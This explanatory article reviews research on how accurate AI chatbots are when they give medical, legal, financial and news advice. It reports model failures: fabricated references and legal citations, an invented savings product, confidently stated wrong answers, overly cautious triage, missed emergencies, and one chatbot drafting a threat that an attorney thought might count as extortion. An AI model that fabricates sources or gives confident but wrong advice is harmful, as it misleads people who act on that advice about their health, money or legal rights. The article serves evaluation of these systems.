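The test format can also make models look worse. On an asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a lettered option.

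OpenAI told Riddle that the Mount Sinai test doesn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. The replication partly supports this, since a real user can answer a follow-up question, but it doesn't show that a frightened person will come back with a glucose reading.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. Mount Sinai researchers tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When they added normal blood test results to the same case, it appeared in none.

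*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases that real people had described in an online community. Each model assessed every case ten times, choosing between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better on average. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right only 52% of the time.

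Of the 217 errors, 216 were too cautious. Thirty of the 45 cases called for an ordinary doctor's visit, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 67% while missing every emergency. GPT-5.2 scored lower but was probably safer, although it's hard to be sure with only two emergencies in the set. The models also gave inconsistent answers. In 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high was right on some of its ten tries and wrong on others.

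Existing services make mistakes too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the British health service's online symptom checker on five emergencies, far too few to rank them. Both chatbots recognized all five, but the symptom checker referred a patient with a sight-threatening eye condition for a phone call from a nurse.

### Answers to patients' questions

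Many health questions are about facts rather than urgency, such as whether a supplement works or what side effects a vaccine has. Nicholas Tiller, of the Lundquist Institute in California, led a study of such questions in BMJ Open. In February 2025 his team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated an answer as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

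I would be a mistake to read this as a coin toss on everyday questions.

The team chose subjects where misinformation is common and worded the questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. Cha gives the example "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?", which assumes that raw milk has health benefits. The chatbots were also old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, from November 2022, and the other four chatbots date from 2024.

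However, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, the kind people tend to ask. The chatbots also almost always answered with confidence, giving few caveats and refusing only two of 250 questions, so the tone of an answer gave readers little help in spotting the bad ones.

When Cha asked the companies about this study and the Mass General Brigham one, OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI didn't respond. Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, and that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions. A person using a chatbot alone at home has no professional to do that review. Meta said more than 1,000 physicians had helped train the updated model it had just released.

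Chatbots make fewer errors on ordinary patient questions than on questions meant to trick them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues evaluated four chatbots' answers to patients seeking medical advice. Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. The rosacea paper also found that newer models still invent references. Between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

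The advice may be improving. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four newer chatbots with 11 questions each about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the flawed answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The choice of product mattered in this test, though it covered only one injury and a short list of questions.

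Chatbots' performance also depends on who the user claims to be. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could find the studies behind 20 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. The chatbots missed some of the studies and found fewer when the user claimed to be a patient or a clinician than when the user claimed to be a researcher. Tests that use expert-style prompts may therefore overstate how well chatbots work for patients.

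### What people decide with a chatbot's help

In all of these tests, researchers wrote or selected the questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead had 1,298 people in the UK ask their own questions. The team worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. Participants then had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it.

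When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well on both. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that most of the control group used a search engine, and that the group named the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically meaningful lead over the chatbot users.

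When participants used the models, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points in naming the condition but by only 12 in choosing what to do. The models weren't very good at the second task to begin with. Even if every participant had given them every detail and followed their advice exactly, participants would still have made the wrong choice more than 40% of the time.

People tended to reveal their symptoms bit by bit and left some information out, and partial or irrelevant details could mislead the models. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding on the brain told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other called it a "terrible headache," and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter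 painkillers, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

The difference between those messages matters medically because a sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of a brain bleed. GPT-4o was right to react to it, but it should have asked the other person how the headache had started before reassuring them. Bean told Riddle that doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients don't realize they should mention.

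The chatbots also sometimes gave wrong or incomplete answers, and participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures, so developers can't find them just by having one LLM play the patient for another.

People who know some medicine seem to benefit more from using an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with an LLM picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases and models differed from those in the British study, so the users' training may not fully explain the difference in results.

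GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were leading models in late 2024 but are now far behind the best ones. OpenAI told Riddle that it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may well ask better questions, but they don't always ask any. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

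No one appears to have repeated the British experiment with current models. The closest study is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which ran in Google's health app until May 2026. It compared structured AI agents with a basic chatbot for helping people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Every group had AI, so the trial can't show whether people do better with a chatbot than without one. A repeat should also use people with real symptoms if possible, because Bean's participants were acting out a written scenario. A person in pain can describe it in more detail and has more reason to listen to the answer.

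### A fair figure for a member of the public

About four in five AI answers to factual questions about a known condition are probably free of misleading statements. This is roughly the rate in the wrist study and for the best chatbot in the Draelos evaluation. The rate should be higher for the best current products and lower for subjects like stem cells and diets. It doesn't cover references, which need a separate check.

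When members of the public use a chatbot to decide what to do, the only accuracy figure from a large trial is 44%, and it comes from models that few people still use. The figure is probably too low for today's chatbots, but nobody knows by how much. Chatbot users in the trial did no better than a control group with search engines. Advice from AI may still be "substantially better than nothing," as Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle.

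Chatbots correctly judge how urgently someone should seek care in 44% to 90% of test cases, depending on the model, the cases and the number of options. These overall scores don't distinguish unnecessary appointments from missed emergencies. Kopka and colleagues' 45 cases reflect the mix of problems that people look up online, and 2 of them (4.4%) were emergencies. If a chatbot underrates 17% to 52% of emergencies, as in the Mount Sinai test and its replication, then 0.7% to 2.3% of people asking about symptoms would have an emergency and get advice that was not urgent enough. The true rate is probably lower, because those tests used difficult emergencies.

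That is a small risk for one person, but ChatGPT gets more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News. If one in a hundred came from someone deciding whether to seek care, even the 0.7% rate would mean about 2,800 emergencies a day rated as less urgent than they were.

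## How accurate AI is in law

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compares how three generations of OpenAI's models answered whether someone who shouts "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager and leaves the building still has a job. GPT-2, from 2019, rambled about having worked for the company for ten years. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it wasn't a lawyer and offered general information. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro assumed that the person was in California and answered that the employer would probably treat the outburst as an immediate resignation.

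The last answer is easily the most useful of the three, but it could be wrong for anyone who doesn't live in California. Medicine has less of this problem because conditions such as migraine don't differ from state to state.

### Passing one test and failing another

A good legal answer applies the current law of the right jurisdiction. It cites statutes and court decisions that exist and support its point, and its reasoning fits the person's facts. *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of AI products with lawyers by the San Francisco testing company Vals AI, includes examples of answers that meet only some of these conditions.

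One question was how many US states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, correct as of March 2025, was three, but Colorado's program was due to end on July 1. ChatGPT answered in July and correctly found that two of the three states had such laws in force. However, it cited only an article on the subject, not the laws themselves.

Another question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. A finance lawyer would see that the sponsor is selling securities. Some of the AI products treated it as a question about real estate, so even an accurate quotation from a genuine statute would not have helped. The lawyers scored 100% on this question, and the AI products scored between 3% and 80%.

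### Tools that promised no hallucinations

In 2023, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its methods avoided hallucinations. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Magesh and Surani tested these claims in a preregistered Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated more often.

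The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), describes hallucination as incorrect or misleading information, which covers more than invented cases. A tool can cite only real decisions and still misstate what the court decided. So the LexisNexis slogan and the Stanford result don't strictly contradict each other, though a lawyer who read the slogan probably expected better than one bad answer in six.

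General-purpose models did far worse in another study from 2024. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%. The questions were different from the Stanford ones, so the difference in rates doesn't measure how much looking things up helps. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

### Four AI products and a law firm

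In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three products made for lawyers: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers supplied by a US firm answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

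Counting only the questions each product answered, ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products. Graders gave each answer up to three points, so the score isn't the percentage of answers that were right. An answer could earn one point for a correct basic conclusion even if its errors were serious enough to cast doubt on the whole answer. The legal products scored higher on sources, by an average of six percentage points.

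The lawyers' score is also hard to interpret. Their answers were shorter and may have left out things the graders were looking for, but fewer of them scored zero. Someone who will act on a single answer may care more about avoiding a zero than about thoroughness.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, more than twice the lead in the total scores, so it is unclear how Vals AI calculated them.

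Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. Participation was voluntary, and vendors could withdraw before publication. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results don't show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

A more recent comparison favored AI more strongly. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then judged answers without knowing whether a colleague or an LLM had written them. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). They also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*). But the study tested AI as a tutor, and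 explaining contract law to a student is easier than advising a client whose contract you haven't seen.

### Good at legal reasoning, worse at legal research

Current models do well on LegalBench, a benchmark of 162 tasks such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) on October 1, 2026, with 88.6%, and dozens of other models scored above 84%.

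Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, also from Vals AI, gave thirteen models a harder job. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 open-ended questions about US law and listed everything a correct answer must contain, 9.4 items on average. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it included every item and all of its sources checked out. Five of the models show how differently the two tests can turn out:

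| Model | LegalBench | Research, partial credit | Research, fully correct | Fully correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% | 83.4% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.4% | 80.1% | 29.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 75.4% | 20.8% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 75.3% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.5% | 68.8% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3 score within three points of each other on LegalBench, but GPT-5.5 gave a fully correct research answer more than twice as often as either of the other two. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the thirteen models tested, was fully correct on 42.9% of questions and scored 85.4% with partial credit.

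The other 57% of its answers weren't necessarily wrong, since an answer with nine of ten required items counts as a failure. But across all the models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one item with the highest weight, the category that includes the central legal conclusion. About 70% of answers had all of the most important points, but only about 27% met every requirement. Another 4.3% had all the right content but failed because a source was invalid or didn't match what the model claimed about it.

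The models did best on health law, where 44.2% of answers were fully correct on average, and worst on family law, where 14.9% were. The best model for family law reached 24.4%. The low family law scores are discouraging for the public, because far more people need help with a divorce or custody dispute than with hospital regulation.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Searching more didn't help, though. Kimi K2.6 made about 112 tool calls per question, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29.

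GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a trial with 45 answers, its pass-or-fail grades matched the majority view of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, slightly below the attorneys' own agreement rate of 87.9%. Because lawyers disagree about one answer in eight, no grader could score the models very precisely. The models all came out between February and June 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

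### Real laws that don't support the point

Invented cases get the most attention because courts have punished lawyers for citing them, but citing a real law for something it doesn't say may be much more common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real legal provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that doesn't exist. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B.

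Users can catch an invented law by searching for it, but they have to read and understand a real law to notice that it was cited for the wrong point, and people who can do that have less need for a chatbot.

Models are especially bad at recalling citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without search, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 on finding or completing a citation. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but wrong or poorly matching authority more than 94% of the time.

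*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in citation hallucinations from older to newer GPT models, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The reported rates also depend on which database researchers use to check the citations, because a real but obscure case looks invented if the database lacks it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) kept the models' answers the same and changed only the database, and the reported hallucination rate changed.

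### Questions from people without a lawyer

Attorneys' research questions use the right terms and usually include the right facts. There is less evidence on how chatbots handle questions from tenants, employees or divorcing parents, though several tests came out in the fall of 2026.

The broadest test, by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, covers civil legal problems. In 252 scenarios from six US states, GPT-5 played a person seeking help from 23 models, which could search the web and ask follow-up questions. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met 78% to 87% of the experts' criteria when explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help center. Most models often listed a national directory instead, which leaves the person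 to work out which program covers their area.

Vals AI had set 80% of the criteria overall as the threshold for a dependable first contact. None of the 23 met it, although Qwen 3.8 Max came close with 76.4%. For many people the alternative is worse. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found that low-income Americans got too little or no help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

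Immigration law changes quickly, and chatbots often get recent rules wrong. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (October 28, 2026) tests 25 models on 262 questions from people including employers, university advisors and immigrants with temporary protection from deportation. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, meeting 75.4% of the grading criteria on average, but only 26.3% of its answers met all of them. The 25 models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law and 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Even with web search, the best model met 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules.

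There is less evidence on consumer law, and it is older. In *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), legal experts in India rated a specialist consumer-law chatbot about as accurate as larger general models such as ChatGPT-4.0 and Claude 3.5.

### Facts the user doesn't mention

Scale AI, a company, and a Singapore government agency tested 19 models on 1,100 questions that lawyers wrote about Singapore law, including employment, property and family law (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). The lawyers left essential facts out of 760 questions, and a simulated user could supply them if the model asked. Sehwag introduces the test with the example of someone caught speeding in Singapore who asks a chatbot what the penalty is. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and how many demerit points the driver already has.

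Without web search, the models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. On average, they asked about only 39% of the facts that the lawyers considered relevant. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios, so they weren't very good at telling whether facts were missing.

Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion 55.6% of the time, a wrong one 32.1% of the time and none 12.3% of the time. Similarly, Vals AI found that on immigration questions, models that asked the user more questions got credit for doing so but gave no better legal guidance.

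Users can also start from a wrong idea of the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may accept that mistaken premise and build its answer on it. Escher and colleagues found a related problem when they had four attorneys each review ten chatbot conversations based on real court cases. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would have started with the homeowner's finances, because delay may be pointless unless it gives the person time to sell the house for more or find another solution.

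Other advice could have made things worse. One model, Llama 4 Scout, drafted a threat to file a complaint with the state's insurance department, which an attorney thought might count as extortion. In immigration cases, chatbots listed too few documents for a complete application, and the authorities could reject or deny an incomplete one.

Forty conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the attorneys didn't review any human advice for comparison. Lawyers also have a financial interest in keeping others from giving legal advice. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers complain about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do. Still, the attorneys' criticisms about missing facts agree with the results of the much larger test in Singapore.

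Chatbots now give legal advice more freely. Escher and colleagues ran 65 scenarios through 23 models and found that 58.4% of the responses went beyond general information and gave advice that US courts reserve for lawyers. The rate for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, was about 36 percentage points higher than for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between those releases, Anthropic dropped its instruction to avoid giving specific legal advice. Much of the advice may be sound, so these figures don't measure error, but a model that applies the law to someone's case has more chances to make a mistake than one that only explains the law.

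None of these tests follows a person to the end of a case. A tenant may get a correct explanation of eviction law but miss the date for replying to the court, or send the right form to the wrong office. If the deadline is one of ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that omits it can still score 90%. The use of simulated users is also a weakness, because in the British medical trial, tests with simulated patients did not predict the trouble real people had with chatbots.

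A lawyer could catch some of these mistakes, and 81% of the responses in Escher and colleagues' test suggested contacting one or another outside source of help. But the typical model's referral rate fell by about 13 percentage points between the first and second messages, so a person who keeps asking questions is less likely to see that suggestion again.

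## How accurate AI is in finance

If you ask a chatbot for the current rate of capital gains tax, you can check its answer on a government website. If a bank analyst asks how much profit a company made, the answer depends on the accounts and on which costs the analyst thinks should count. If someone asks whether a share will go up next year, nobody can check the answer yet. Even a year later, one result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because shares correctly given a 70% chance of rising will still fall about three times in ten.

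Researchers use different tests for how well AI answers household money questions, does professional analysis and forecasts investments, and a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the others.

### Fifteen questions about money

Which?, a British consumer organization, tested the free versions of five AI tools in 2026. Its researchers used search trends to pick 15 common questions about pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages. They asked each tool all 15 and scored every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria.

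| Tool | Overall | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Relevance and usefulness | Honesty | Clarity and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68% | 67% | 69% | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% | 60% | 66% | 69% | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 63% | 61% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 58% | 54% | 58% | 65% | 66% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 58% | 47% | 56% | 69% | 68% |

Gemini's 67% for accuracy means that its answers earned an average of 13.4 marks out of 20, not that a third of them were false. Ten perfect answers and five worthless ones would produce about that average, but so could 15 mostly correct answers that each left something out. The overall score is even less like an error rate, because accuracy makes up only a fifth of it.

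The tools did best when the answer was easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth. They were also fairly good at asking for missing facts, which was a weakness in the legal tests. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked about salary and three also asked about the deposit.

Some of the errors could have cost a user money. When the researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product, Copilot quoted wrong rates and the other three failed to find the best rates. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that were out of date since October 2024. ChatGPT recommended a pension advice service that no longer exists. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* describes similar mistakes in the 2025 test.

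Several tools also gave answers that applied to the US unless the researchers mentioned that they were in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A British traveler who believed the chatbots might fail to declare an illness and have a claim refused.

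Google replied that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and that it hadn't seen the actual searches or responses. It has a point about the ranking. If a tool's accuracy scores typically varied by 20 percentage points from one question to the next, its average over 15 questions would have a margin of error of about 10 points, more than the gap between first place and last. But individual mistakes, such as naming a savings account that doesn't exist, are still mistakes however small the sample.

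OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with web search enabled, and that it isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser. But ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread when the researchers asked about council tax, so it had evidently searched the web for at least one answer. Microsoft also said its AI isn't meant to replace professional advice, and Perplexity didn't comment.

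### One missing deadline fails the answer

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports much worse results, with an average error rate of 57% among the 17 models still in use. Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, tested 18 models in all, asking each one 121 questions five times. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) says that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

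An answer that was perfect except for one missing deadline might earn 16 or 17 marks out of 20 from Which? and would fail Saturn's test. Over half of the failures Saturn counted were incomplete answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated rules for 2.3%. If Saturn counted each failed answer only once, about 5% of all answers failed because of an invented or outdated rule.

Saturn benefits if people think general chatbots are bad at finance, so its choice of a strict standard deserves some suspicion. The differences within its results are more useful than the headline result. The pass rate was 54% for general questions that needed no calculation and 12% for questions that combined several tax rules with precise figures. Paid models passed 51% of the time and free ones 37%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on the hard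 questions. As in medicine, the wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones.

### Advice without an answer key

There is no single correct answer to how much a person should save or put into shares, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, judged AI advice against economic theory. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their lives, with realistic wages, job losses and market returns.

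Most people would do better by the theory's standards than they do now. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They invested mainly in broad share funds instead of individual stocks or crypto, and reduced their shareholdings after 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

The advice was weaker when people's circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. These faults were partly due to the questions, since a more detailed prompt from the researchers reduced them.

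Men and women also received different advice. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended share funds came from differences in what they wrote. The rest appeared when Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label to otherwise identical prompts.

The choice of chatbot can also change the advice. University of Georgia researchers gave seven chatbots the same three cases, varying only the person's race and gender. All seven gave the traditional advice to withdraw 4% of retirement savings a year, as Peat (2026) reports in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*. But Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average for the other chatbots. The researchers considered the advice sound overall.

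Human advisers are also an imperfect standard. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which nine LLMs and 190 professional advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI configurations were more cautious than the advisers, though some newer models took more risk. Over 20 years, the most cautious configuration would turn £100,000 into about £189,100, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical 1% annual fee would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, removing nearly all of the difference. The advisers also showed signs of projecting their own preferences onto clients.

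Even a model that gives consistent advice would have trouble when people's answers to its questions change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven LLMs on 800 real household profiles, changing only the person's stated willingness to take risks. Most models adjusted their advice as much as they did when told that this answer was very reliable. Yet in a national US survey, 41% of households chose a different answer two years later. If the models allowed for that unreliability, their recommendations would change only about 30% to 42% as much.

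### Reading company accounts

Professional analysis is easier to mark because it usually ends in a number. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests models on the work of a junior investment banking analyst. The models search company filings and do calculations. They can get partial credit, but they get none if they miss an essential fact. In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. By October 16 Gemini 4 Argon had raised the top score to 65.4%, according to LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*.

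Scores depend heavily on the task. In June, the best scores were above 70% for summarizing filings and for basic calculations, but no higher than 23% for building financial models or analyzing the prices paid in past takeovers. No AI model got more than 46% of the answers completely right.

The scores also understate progress, because Vals AI has made the test harder. OpenAI's o3 led the first version with 48.3%, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. For the current version, Vals AI replaced the easier questions about finding figures and tightened the rules on rounding, so the rise from 64.4% in May to 65.4% in October reflects more progress than the one-point difference suggests.

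Some of the lost marks are debatable. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. A model answered that the company as a whole did not, but parts of it did, because regulators apply the rule state by state. It cited a news report about $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri. The marking scheme required a plain no for both years, so the answer scored 60%, though an analyst might well prefer it.

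*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 928 questions, giving points for each step as well as marking the final answer. In one question, a user who regards software development as a real cost asks whether Dayforce, a software company, overstated its adjusted profit. The model has to find the company's figure of $410.5 million, see that it leaves out $90.1 million of development costs, and subtract. The best model earned 58.8% of the points, and none got more than 45% of the final answers right. The differences between models came more from finding the right figures and definitions than from arithmetic.

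Those results understate AI's accuracy in everyday work, since the test included only questions that at least two AI systems had failed. AI does better on exams. The Daily Upside's *AI Bots Passed the CFA Level III Exam* reports that a few chatbots did very well on a test for investment professionals that about half of human candidates fail. But professional analysts still scored higher on complete research reports in August 2026, with 2.84 on a four-point quality scale against 2.31 for the best AI, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*.

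### Picking shares

An AI system can look like a good forecaster because it has memorized the outcomes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) also found that the apparent investing skill of standard models fell sharply outside the period they had memorized.

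The timing of news can create the same illusion. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when the test allowed trades at the day's closing price on news published that evening, but lost about 0.07% per trade when the trades were made the next morning.

Wang guarded against both problems and ran six small and mid-size models through the stock markets of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, in 91 runs. After Wang accounted for general market movements and common investing styles, no run showed statistically significant skill. The models' trades did about as well as trades in random companies from the same sector. In 2026, no model averaged a return above 8.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%.

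In a single run, luck could easily hide real skill or look like skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A single run would have needed an extra return of about 14% a year to stand out from chance. Someone who makes money from one chatbot tip has therefore learned almost nothing about the chatbot's skill. The average return across all runs is better evidence, and it was 2.3% a year below the return expected from the models' market exposure and investing styles.

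Larger models might do better, and AI can be useful in finance without predicting which investments will perform best. Koijen and Levy (2026) found in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* that an AI-based method could improve on older machine learning and produce readable explanations of price movements. However, explaining past price movements is easier than predicting future ones.

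### Systems that customers never see

Banks also use AI internally, for instance to detect fraudulent payments. Customers rarely see an error rate for these systems. Banks have some reason not to disclose much, since details of which frauds go undetected would help criminals.

A single published accuracy figure wouldn't help customers much. Suppose that 100 out of every million payments are fraudulent, and a system blocks 90 of them along with 0.1% of the genuine payments. It makes the right decision about 99.9% of the time, but it blocks about 1,000 genuine payments, so more than nine in ten of the payments it blocks are genuine. To judge the system, a customer would need to know both how much fraud it misses and how many genuine payments it blocks.

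Randall mentions a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, that most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error. This doesn't show how often AI makes errors either, because a firm that sent one bad spreadsheet counts the same as a firm that sends one every day.

Customers can't judge from their own experience how accurate their bank's AI is. A person whose card has always worked can't tell whether the bank's system is excellent or has never had to catch a fraud on that card. In a YouGov survey, 19% of Americans said they trust AI in financial services, but few of them could have known how often their own bank's systems are right.

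## How accurate AI is on news and current affairs

On May 30, 2025, the Dutch public broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the pope was. Copilot answered that it was Francis and added that he had died on April 21.

News goes out of date faster than facts about medicine and law, and old articles stay online for a chatbot to find. For example, "Francis" was the right answer to "Who is the pope?" for twelve years, but no longer is. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. Whether that is too few depends heavily on the accuracy test, because published failure rates range from 7% to 90%.

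### Forty-five percent of what?

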